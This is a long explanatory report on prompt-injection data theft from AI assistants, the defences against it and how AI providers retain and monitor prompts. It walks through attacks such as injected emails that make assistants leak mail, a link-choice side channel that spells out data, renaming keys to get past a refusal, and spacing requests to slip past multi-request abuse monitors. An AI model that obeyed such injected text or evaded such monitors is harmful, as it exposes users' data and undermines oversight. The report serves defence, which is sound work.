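New ways to send data out keep appearing, often through sites that the vendor has approved. Examples include Teams, Bing and Google Forms, and Willison's running collection, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, contains three more. Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had lapsed, so researchers registered it themselves. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker with an account there could have it upload a victim's files to them. The approved list for Google's programming tool Antigravity included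 a site where anyone can record incoming requests. A list of approved sites restricts where the data goes first, but not what those sites let other people do with it.

In a July 2026 attack on Claude's chat app, researcher Ayush Paul used a website to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic didn't let Claude open web addresses that Claude had made up, which blocks the usual way of stealing data by writing it into an address. But Claude could follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul's site had a link for each letter, so Claude spelled out the data by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links it found on pages it had opened.

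That design still limited the damage. A choice among 26 links can carry at most 4.7 bits, enough for one letter, so stealing an email of 2,000 letters would take about 2,000 page requests. The Superhuman attack took parts of 40 emails in one answer. Blocking the easier ways to send data out makes theft slower and more noticeable, even if it remains possible.

Some vendors expect users to manage the risk. Google listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue that it was working on. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, answered a similar report by advising users to connect only tools that read trusted content. The example firm would find that advice hard to follow, because it would have to disconnect the mailbox.

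Researchers have reported more Copilot flaws since EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another that let outsiders obtain information through Copilot, with the same 9.3 severity score as EchoLeak and no known exploitation. In May 2026, Willison covered an attack on Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, which could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails could leak links for downloading the user's files. OpenAI's products have had the same problem. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* shows a malicious email making the Codex agent send out the full contents of other emails.

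### What the reports can prove

Researchers at companies that sell related security products discovered all four main cases. Ravia's report recommends protective software from his company, Aim, while Varonis sells data security and PromptArmor monitors AI vendors for its customers. These commercial interests are a reason to discount phrases such as "weapon", and Ravia's statement that existing public guardrails don't address the problem is also an argument for buying Aim's. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since Microsoft issued catalogue numbers for EchoLeak and SearchLeak and fixed all three Copilot flaws. According to PromptArmor's timeline, Superhuman switched off features within one working day of the report.

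The reports can't show how common such flaws are, because researchers publish the attacks that work and rarely mention the products they failed to break. A growing number of reports may mean that assistants are becoming less safe, but the number would also grow if more researchers were looking or if firms were connecting assistants to more data.

The discoverers say even less about how often criminals use these methods. None of them names a victim, but only EchoLeak's discoverer reports that the vendor had ruled victims out. Victims would also find the attacks hard to notice. EchoLeak kept the attacker's email out of the sources Copilot listed, Reprompt continued after the user closed the chat, and an employee who saw SearchLeak's odd answer might have taken it for an ordinary Copilot mistake.

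## What protects the data when a filter fails?

If the stranger's email gets past the prompt filter, the example firm has to rely on safeguards that work without recognising an attack. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Rich Harang of Nvidia, speaking at a security conference in August 2025, advised developers to assume the model is vulnerable and design the system accordingly. He also warned that an attacker can use anything the model can access. The firm can therefore give the model access to less data and restrict what its output can trigger.

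### Giving the assistant less to read

Correcting permissions protects files that too many people can open. The payroll analyst shared the salary spreadsheet with all 2,000 employees, although only three directors needed it. Once the firm limits access to the analyst and those directors, retrieval no longer adds the file to anyone else's prompts, so the purchasing manager's question about pay no longer reveals her colleagues' salaries.

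The repair also helps against attacks such as SearchLeak, in which the attacker could reach anything that the person who clicked the link could open. If each employee has a 1% chance of clicking on a malicious link, it is practically certain that at least one of 2,000 employees will, compared with a 3.9% chance that at least one of four will.

A firm with a million files can't review them all, so it makes sense to start with those open to everybody. An auditor can look for these by asking the assistant about pay, dismissals and bids from an ordinary employee's account and seeing which files come back. But fixing permissions doesn't protect the manager's own mailbox, where they are already correct.

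Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current job requires, can protect the mailbox. To answer the manager's question about contract changes, the assistant needs the supplier's emails, the contract folder and her calendar. It doesn't need a tool for sending mail or her messages about bank details. If the software withholds both, the stranger's email may still cause the model to request the bank messages, but the software will block the search.

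It is hard to know in advance what a task requires. Administrators can write fixed rules for common tasks. Progent, a research system, has a language model write rules for each request and revise them as the work goes on, while ordinary code checks every tool call against them. A simpler method, Tool Filter, has a model remove the tools that a task seems not to need. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 successful injections with Tool Filter on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 152 without it. Some attacks still work because they can use the remaining tools. For example, if the manager had asked the assistant to email a summary to a colleague, the assistant would have needed the sending tool, and an injection could have used it too.

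Checking permissions at retrieval keeps forbidden files out of the prompt, but only if the software checks the rights of the person asking. If the firm instead connected its assistant through one account that can read everything, and told the model to withhold what each user shouldn't see, anyone who could persuade the model to ignore that instruction could read everything too. The permissions also have to be current. If the firm fixes the spreadsheet's permissions at 9 a.m. but its search index keeps the old ones until midnight, the assistant may go on quoting the salaries all day.

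### Closing the ways out

In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that the browser loaded automatically. If the firm's assistant never loads outside images, never opens a web address that the model wrote, and sends mail only to colleagues, the stranger receives nothing even if the model follows his instructions. These restrictions would hardly affect answering a question about a contract, but the assistant could not write to suppliers. Data could also leave through any outside site that the firm still allows, as it did through Google Forms in the Superhuman attack.

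When the assistant needs to send data out, the software can ask a person first. It should show the actual recipient and data, because an injection could influence the model's description of them. The purchasing manager would probably refuse to send twelve messages about bank details to an address she has never seen. But if the software asked only about emails, she wouldn't be asked about data sent in an image request.

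Frequent questions make people careless. If one prompt in 20 led to an outgoing action, the example firm's employees would get 2,000 questions a day, nearly all about harmless actions. Fixed rules could decide many of these cases, but only if the software tracked where the data came from and who may read it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data with its sources and permissions, and keeps the labels attached as software copies, combines and passes on the data. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft used this method to build an assistant called FIDES.

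Each piece of data gets two labels when a tool reads it. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. In the example firm, the purchasing manager's question is trusted. The supplier's email is untrusted because an outsider wrote it, and its readers are the supplier and the manager. The draft contract is trusted, and its readers are the manager, the finance director and the firm's lawyer.

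When the software combines data, it labels the result with the restrictions of every source. A summary of the email and the draft is untrusted because part of it came from outside. Only people who may read every source may read the summary, as with an answer in a shared channel. In this case, only the manager may read it, because the supplier may not read the draft and the director and the lawyer did not receive the email.

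The software labels the model's decisions too. Everything in a prompt can affect what the model writes, so once an untrusted email enters the prompt, the software labels any tool call the model then makes as untrusted, whether or not the email influenced it.

Before carrying out a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the rule for that tool. A payment might require a trusted decision. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a call to a tool that sends data out if the decision is trusted or if every recipient may already read the data. The table applies this rule to four messages.

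| Message | Is the decision trusted? | May the recipient read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager has the draft contract sent to the director | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| The manager has the supplier's email forwarded to the director | Yes | No | Allowed, because she chose to share it |
| An outside email makes the assistant send the supplier a copy of his own message | No | Yes | Allowed, because he already has it |
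| The stranger's email makes the assistant send him the draft contract | No | No | Refused, or put to the manager |

The code refuses the last message without having to recognise the stranger's email as hostile. A firm could also set a stricter rule that requires both conditions.

A simple version of this system would block too much. If the manager asked the assistant to send the director a summary of the supplier's email, the assistant would have to read the email first. Its next tool call would then be untrusted, so the code would block the summary.

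FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The software stores the email in a variable, a named container, and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the email. The software stores the summary in another variable, and the planning model has the summary sent to the director without reading it. An injection in the email can distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add a step.

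Some plans depend on what an email says, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which gives an attacker one bit of influence and hardly any room for instructions. The planning model can also open the variable and read the whole email, but its later decisions are then untrusted.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step involves reading untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts the information, and the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.

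The separation alone isn't enough. Suppose the manager asks CaMeL to find her supplier's new address in her mail and send him the draft contract. The program reads the mail, extracts the address and sends the file. The stranger can't add a step, but his email can supply a false address. CaMeL therefore also checks where values come from. A rule that recipients' addresses must come from a trusted source would stop the contract from going to the stranger, but it would also block delivery to the supplier if his real address appeared only in an email.

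CaMeL applies its rules only when the program calls a tool, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software maps every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. It reports any violation to the planning model, which can try to repair the program. The map only approximates loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

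### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. No injection caused a forbidden action when the rules were on, but 21 succeeded when they were off, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each assistant completed without an attack.

| Assistant | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Average |
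|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Labels and rules, but no variables | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with its rules on | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

In office work, the category closest to the example firm's, FIDES completed about a fifth fewer tasks than the unprotected assistant. Some failures were deliberate refusals, such as on a banking task that required following instructions in a file. Others happened because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, increased FIDES's lead over the simple labelled assistant from 8 to 16 percentage points, so newer models may reduce the loss further.

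The security result relied on ideal labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, and the rules offer no protection if the firm marks a hostile document as trusted.

CaMeL's developers reported a smaller loss. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant, but processed nearly three times as much text. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, however, require the assistant to change its plan along the way.

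*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a shop's website might ask the assistant to log in with a code that arrives by email. CaMeL fixes its program at the start, so it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models tested. It also let no attacks through, but an assistant that completes no tasks offers little opportunity for attack. Progent completed 3% to 25% of the tasks, depending on the model. GPT-4o completed 53% without protection and 7% when Progent controlled its access.

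Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of labels. The comparisons count every task the unprotected assistant completes, although a real product would ask for approval before consequential actions. An assistant with labels needs to ask only when its rules don't allow an action. In their tests, basic labels cut the approvals needed by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. At the example firm, that would reduce 2,000 questions a day to about 1,330 at best.

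The Prudentia system tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it, so an email that lists ten jobs requires one answer instead of ten. However, if the user endorses an email without noticing a hidden passage, that passage can influence everything the assistant does next. The tests included no attacks and assumed that people would approve every request, so they measured how often people would have to answer, not whether people would catch an injection.

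### Testing against attackers who adapt

By June 2026, developers had tested these systems mostly on fixed attacks, the same method that had made prompt filters look much stronger than they were. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports an independent test of Progent by the security company LaunchSafe, which used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and ran the test three times.

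Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then disguised the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved, hoping that the model writing Progent's rules would allow it. This succeeded 2.6% of the time. They suspect that the gentler wording also made the assistant less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to the weaker attack as to Progent.

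With Progent, the share of ordinary tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls. The test gives little evidence about the example firm, because no attack succeeded in the office environment even without Progent. The small model did not follow injected instructions when it was only reading and summarising. LaunchSafe builds its own products on this type of defence, and it did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

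Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a broader test of ten defences, including CaMeL and Progent. Their attacker used a language model to rewrite injections over six rounds and learned only how often each version succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against the filter PIGuard from 0% to 28%, compared with a rate of 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues say that rewording an injection doesn't help against CaMeL's rules if they are specified correctly.

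They also found that vague requests are more dangerous. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user let a document determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and in at most 64% of other cases. The purchasing manager is therefore safer asking the assistant for the date of her next supplier meeting than telling it to deal with her inbox.

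These results suggest that fixed rules are harder to beat than filters, but both tests leave room for stronger attacks. Nobody in the LaunchSafe test tried to reach a harmful goal using only actions that Progent already allowed, and its researchers consider this the obvious next experiment. *Adaptive Evaluation* also describes several problems that would remain even if the rules held:

- **Wrong labels at the start.** These systems trust whatever the user types. If the manager pastes the stranger's email into her question, the software treats his instructions as hers.
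- **Tasks that need outside instructions.** If she asks the assistant to accept any meeting request in her mail, an outsider's text has to be able to change her calendar. Asking her to approve each change brings back the problem of careless approval.
- **Misleading text.** The rules control actions, so an injected email can still put false information into a summary.
- **Side channels.** An attacker may learn something from which actions the assistant takes, even if no secret appears in them. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. Paul's attack on Claude used the same principle when it spelled out data through a choice of links.

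### Filtering for secrets the firm already knows

An output filter can also work without recognising an attack if it is given the exact information it must withhold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. The operator's instructions to a chatbot contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second model attacked the chatbot with ten prompts per round and rewrote the more successful ones. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

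Each answer received a leak score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for every secret it contained and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name and for phrases from its instructions. The table shows when each configuration first scored at least 0.9.

| Configuration | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Input checked by patterns and a second model | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
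| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Operator's instructions ranked above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | None in 500, but 23 of 5,000 attacks caused minor leaks |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| Everything combined | None in 500 |

Every defence that relied on the chatbot's own model to protect the secrets leaked them. The input check was separate from that model but failed sooner than the others, probably because there are so many ways to phrase a request. A short test would have missed most of these leaks. For the prompt with rules at both ends, the worst leak scored only 0.05 in the first 25 rounds but 0.95 by round 277.

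The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the operator's instructions. Deep and colleagues retested the two configurations that included it and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the total is unclear.

The filter and the leak score both looked for exact text. If the model had paraphrased its instructions, or spelled out a key with a dash between the letters, the filter would have passed the answer and the score would have recorded no leak. Zero recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts therefore doesn't put the true rate below about 0.02%, as it normally would for independent attempts. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap in detection. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security tests for AI systems and that they recommend in the paper.

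The result is most useful for access keys and similar secrets. A key works only if every character is right, so a thief can't use a paraphrase, although he can still ask for the key in encoded form and decode it later. A long random key also almost never appears by chance, so an exact search causes few false alarms.

A model can expose the important information in a contract without quoting it. The main point might be that the supplier wants 4% more from March, which the model could word in many ways. A sentence with ten places where the model can choose among three wordings has 59,049 versions. A search for the contract's exact wording would miss nearly all of them, while a search for "4%" would flag harmless documents every day.

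Whether a disclosure is a leak also depends on the recipient. Nobody who chats with the test chatbot should see its keys, so the filter can block them for everyone. The purchasing manager, however, is supposed to see what her supplier wants, and the same sentence would be a leak if it went to the stranger. The software therefore needs a record of where the sentence is going, which labels provide.

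### Removing credentials and planting canaries

Deep and colleagues, like Rehberger, recommend keeping secrets out of prompts. If the assistant needs a password to query a database, the software that runs the query can hold the password, and the model can request the result without seeing the password. No attack on the model can then extract it. But an injection can still make the assistant run a query, so the data in the database may still be exposed.

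Employees also paste credentials into prompts, and retrieval may find them in old emails. A scanner can replace a key it recognises with a placeholder, as it can with card numbers, so that the key stays out of the inference provider's logs. The scanner checks the text itself, so it works however anyone describes the key. SC Media describes a test in which the programming assistant Cursor refused to search for access keys but found them when the researchers called them "apples". A scanner that knew the format of those keys could still have caught them.

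Removal misses passwords that look like ordinary words, and it can't help once a key has left the firm. The firm then has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

A canary is a unique fake credential or link planted among real data. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so its use shows that somebody has read the data. The example firm could put a fake login for a supplier's website in the purchasing manager's mailbox. If the stranger stole the email and tried the login, the firm would get an alert. The firm could also plant a different canary in each mailbox, folder and log to tell which copy had leaked.

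Canaries work best against thieves looking for credentials. Suppose the manager has 10,000 emails, 50 of which contain canaries. A thief who takes 40 emails at random has an 18% chance of taking a canary, and he may never use it. A thief who searches for passwords is much more likely to find a canary. A thief who wants only the contract will probably set off no alarm. Canaries can also cause false alarms, for instance when security software checks an email by opening every link in it.

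Even a canary that works alerts the firm only after a theft. The firm can then cancel other credentials and look for the cause, but it can't get the emails back.

The table sets each safeguard against the weakness it addresses.

| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | Effect in the example firm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing permissions | Oversharing | Keeps salaries out of other employees' answers | Data the victim may properly open |
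| Limiting access to the task | More access than a request needs | Refuses the search for bank details | Attacks that use only permitted tools |
| Checking permissions at retrieval | A model that can't tell who may see what | Keeps files the manager may not open out of her prompt | Wrong or outdated permissions |
| Closing outgoing channels | Images, links and messages that carry data | Stops the stolen mail from reaching the stranger | Approved sites that pass data on |
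| Asking a person | Outgoing actions that nobody intended | Lets the manager refuse to write to an unknown address | Careless approval |
| Information-flow control | Outside text that controls private data | Refuses to send the stranger the draft contract | Wrong labels, misleading text and side channels |
| Output filter for known secrets | Secrets in the prompt | Blocks an answer that contains a stored key | Paraphrases and encoded text |
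| Removing credentials | Keys in prompts and logs | Keeps a pasted key from the inference provider | Secrets with no recognisable form |
| Canaries | Theft that nobody notices | Raises an alarm when the stranger tries a fake login | Thieves who never use the canary |

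## What do AI providers keep, and do they need to keep it?

The example firm can fix its permissions and plant canaries in its own mail, but it has no such control over the copies of its prompts that its inference provider holds. All 40,000 of its daily prompts pass through the provider's machines, and how long they stay there depends on the product, the contract and occasionally a court order.

### Storing, reading, training and deriving

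A provider can store a prompt's text after the model has answered, let its staff read the stored text, train a model on it, or keep records derived from it, such as a classifier's verdict that the prompt concerned malware. Readers can infer little about the other three practices from a promise about one.

Under its standard API terms, OpenAI stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. OpenAI says it enforces its rules with automated systems that look for violations, and that its team may review what they flag. A customer who has heard only that OpenAI doesn't train on API data might wrongly conclude that nobody there can read it.

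Providers can also keep chats longer when they use them for training or have people review them. In August 2025, Anthropic asked its consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed. In its privacy notice for the Gemini app that year, Google said it could keep chats read by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deleted them sooner.

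Derived records, such as classifier outputs, are the easiest to overlook. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts or answers once it has processed a request. At OpenAI, ZDR keeps the customer's content out of abuse-monitoring logs, but on a plain reading of the company's terms, derived data may remain. A record that an account sent 14 requests about ransomware between midnight and 3 a.m. contains no prompt, but anyone who saw it would suspect that the customer was under attack.

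### What the terms say

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) sets out OpenAI's terms for each version of ChatGPT. *Covered Models* lists the models to which Anthropic applies stricter storage rules. The table combines these with OpenAI's API terms and gives the month when each set was current.

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers | Training on them | Main exceptions |
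|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro (June 2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The user's settings decide | Legal and security reasons |
| ChatGPT Team (June 2025) | Each user decides, and deletion takes up to 30 days | Not by default | Legal duties |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu (June 2025) | Administrators decide, and deletion takes up to 30 days | Not by default | Legal duties |
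| OpenAI API (November 2026) | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, longer in some features | Only if the customer opts in | Legal duties, protection from harm |
| OpenAI API with ZDR (November 2026) | Not in abuse logs, but some features still store them | Only if the customer opts in | Images flagged as child sexual abuse material |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models, business use (November 2026) | At least 30 days | Only with explicit permission | Safety investigations, legal duties, temporary ZDR for some customers |
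| Other Claude models, business use (November 2026) | As the customer's agreement says, which may mean ZDR | Only with explicit permission | Set by the agreement |

Many firms buy these models through a cloud company. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies, but the cloud company may hold the data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Amazon keeps the data of customers who use Claude through its Bedrock service, and Google does the same for customers of its cloud. A firm that has ZDR on Microsoft's Foundry service needs a separate subscription to use the covered models.

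Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and customers there have to apply for zero retention. Zero retention covers Microsoft's own storage and review, but not the logs, saved chat histories or search indexes of the customer's application.

### The exceptions to zero

OpenAI, too, must approve a firm before the firm can use ZDR, and the firm accepts responsibility for its users' conduct. OpenAI also offers a less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets features that store data work as usual.

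Whether ZDR applies depends on which features the firm's software uses. OpenAI lists 28 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends different kinds of requests, and only 13 are eligible. The other 15 include those for stored conversations, uploaded files and document stores for retrieval. If the example firm uploads its mail to one of these document stores so that the assistant can search it, OpenAI might discard each question as soon as the model has answered, but the mail stays on OpenAI's servers until the firm deletes it.

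Even the eligible endpoints store some data for a short time. Prompt caching can keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. When a customer runs a long request in the background, OpenAI stores the answer on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. It keeps spoken answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue.

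Child sexual abuse material is an exception that no contract can remove, because US law requires providers to report it. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans the images and files customers submit and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. An innocent photograph that the classifier mistakes for abuse will therefore be stored and seen by a reviewer.

OpenAI's terms also let it withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, with written notice, so a firm that has ZDR today may not have it on the next model. Two arrangements can replace it. Private Retention stores the content encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep and read content that its classifiers flag, and is for cases where OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

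### When a court overrides deletion

A legal hold is a duty to preserve data for a legal case, and it overrides normal deletion. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in that case to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted.

According to Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and the court confirmed the exemption for Enterprise at a hearing on 27 May. It didn't affect API customers with ZDR because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. If the purchasing manager had asked about her supplier's contract from a personal Plus account that month and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep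 it, but normal deletion would have applied if she had used an Enterprise account from her firm.

The publishers argued that the chats were evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and that every deletion destroyed some of that evidence. They also suspected that people who used the chatbot to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their conversations. Lightcap called the demand an overreach based on speculation. OpenAI told the court that preserving all output was vastly overbroad, and that keeping it indefinitely violated its own policies and industry norms.

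Each side had a point. The publishers couldn't say which deleted chats mattered without seeing them, but nearly all the chats belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case. A sample would reveal much of what the publishers wanted to know. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples. But a sample of chats that users had kept would provide little information about deleted ones.

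OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update, the company said it would still store some user data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small legal and security team could open the remaining data. If a user outside those regions deleted a chat in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, OpenAI might therefore still have had a copy that autumn.

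OpenAI and the publishers then disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs itself and hand over only the conversations relevant to the publishers' works, arguing that the others were private and irrelevant to the case. The publishers wanted the whole sample, which would also show how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Stein found that Wang had given enough weight to privacy, partly because the sample was limited and identifying details were removed. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

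OpenAI had drawn that sample from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. The people in it lost some privacy because they had kept their old chats. Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that language models can infer details such as a writer's location and income from ordinary comments, so removing names and addresses also offers limited protection.

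### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it chose to stop offering zero data retention (ZDR) on them and to require at least 30 days of storage. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, or for business customers who had never had ZDR. By November it covered six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic did not extend the rule to its latest Opus model.

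The argument for the rule starts from the fact that prompt filters can't recognise a harmful series of requests by scoring them one at a time. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. It also mentions extortion campaigns and state espionage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody planning an attack asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

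Stolen credentials are another reason, which matters even when a customer's own staff are honest. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has seen misuse through stolen business accounts. A thief with the example firm's access key could send requests that each look normal, and only a change from the firm's usual pattern would reveal the theft. Anthropic's threat report that September described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), an AI agent in that operation delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

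By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. When automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

These limits did not satisfy many regulated firms. When a bank or law firm lets another company hold its clients' data, it may have to notify the clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage. Some rules also govern who may read privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety. In a risk report that August, Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar policies, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

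### Moving the logs to the customer

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which checks related requests together without letting OpenAI's staff read them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text stays in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and if they find one, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. It can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, investigates in its own systems and may send OpenAI the text to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

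Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan them there. Flags go to the customer's security staff, so the customer has to provide people to review them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), customers had objected less to the review itself than to who did it.

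| Design | Where the text is stored | Who controls the keys | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Nowhere, apart from the exceptions | Nobody, since there is no stored text | Results of checks on single requests |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google for customers of their clouds | The provider, or the customer as an option | Flagged conversations |
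| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage | The customer | Category and severity of an alert |
| Private Safety Processing with OpenAI storage, as previewed | On OpenAI's servers | The customer | Category and severity of an alert |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | An alert and related metadata, but no prompts or answers |

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's new design still requires the text to be stored for 30 days for Fable and Mythos, but customers may now store it in their own cloud. In both companies' designs, "zero" means that the provider keeps no copy.

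Whoever controls the keys determines who can open the stored text, but in practice a scanner can't find an attack in text it can't decrypt, so a customer who holds the key has to let the scanner use it. Holding the key gives the customer a record of each use and the power to withdraw permission. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that in Anthropic's system the cloud company runs Anthropic's software for occasional 15-minute scans. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

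The terms of OpenAI's Private Retention exclude the stored text from human review "unless required by applicable law". Complying with such a requirement would mean decrypting the text, so a customer should ask who can decrypt it.

Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using the example firm's access key, the firm's security staff can check whether anyone there sent the suspicious requests, while the provider's staff could only guess. But if the customer is the attacker, asking it to review the alert achieves nothing. The provider then has only a category and a severity score to act on. As with prompt filters, most alerts may be false when real attacks are rare. A provider that can't read the text must either cut off some innocent customers or let some attackers continue.

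Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has brought Anthropic close to OpenAI's position.

### How many days are enough?

Nobody can piece together an attack from text that was deleted before the attack finished. If the first and last steps are 20 days apart and the provider deletes everything after seven days, no scan of the stored text will include both. This part of Anthropic's argument is sound, but it isn't a reason to keep text for 30 days in particular.

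Suppose a scanner has to see m related requests together before it raises an alarm, and the text stays for R days. An attacker who spaces his requests evenly avoids the alarm if the gap g between them satisfies:

g > R / (m − 1)

If the scanner needs five requests to detect an attack and the provider stores the text for 30 days, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving just over 7.5 days between requests. An operation of 100 requests would then take about two years. If the provider stored the text for only one day, the gap would shrink to just over six hours and the operation would take about 25 days. Longer storage therefore slows a patient attacker considerably but doesn't stop him. He can also work faster by spreading the requests over several accounts, unless the provider can tell that they belong together.

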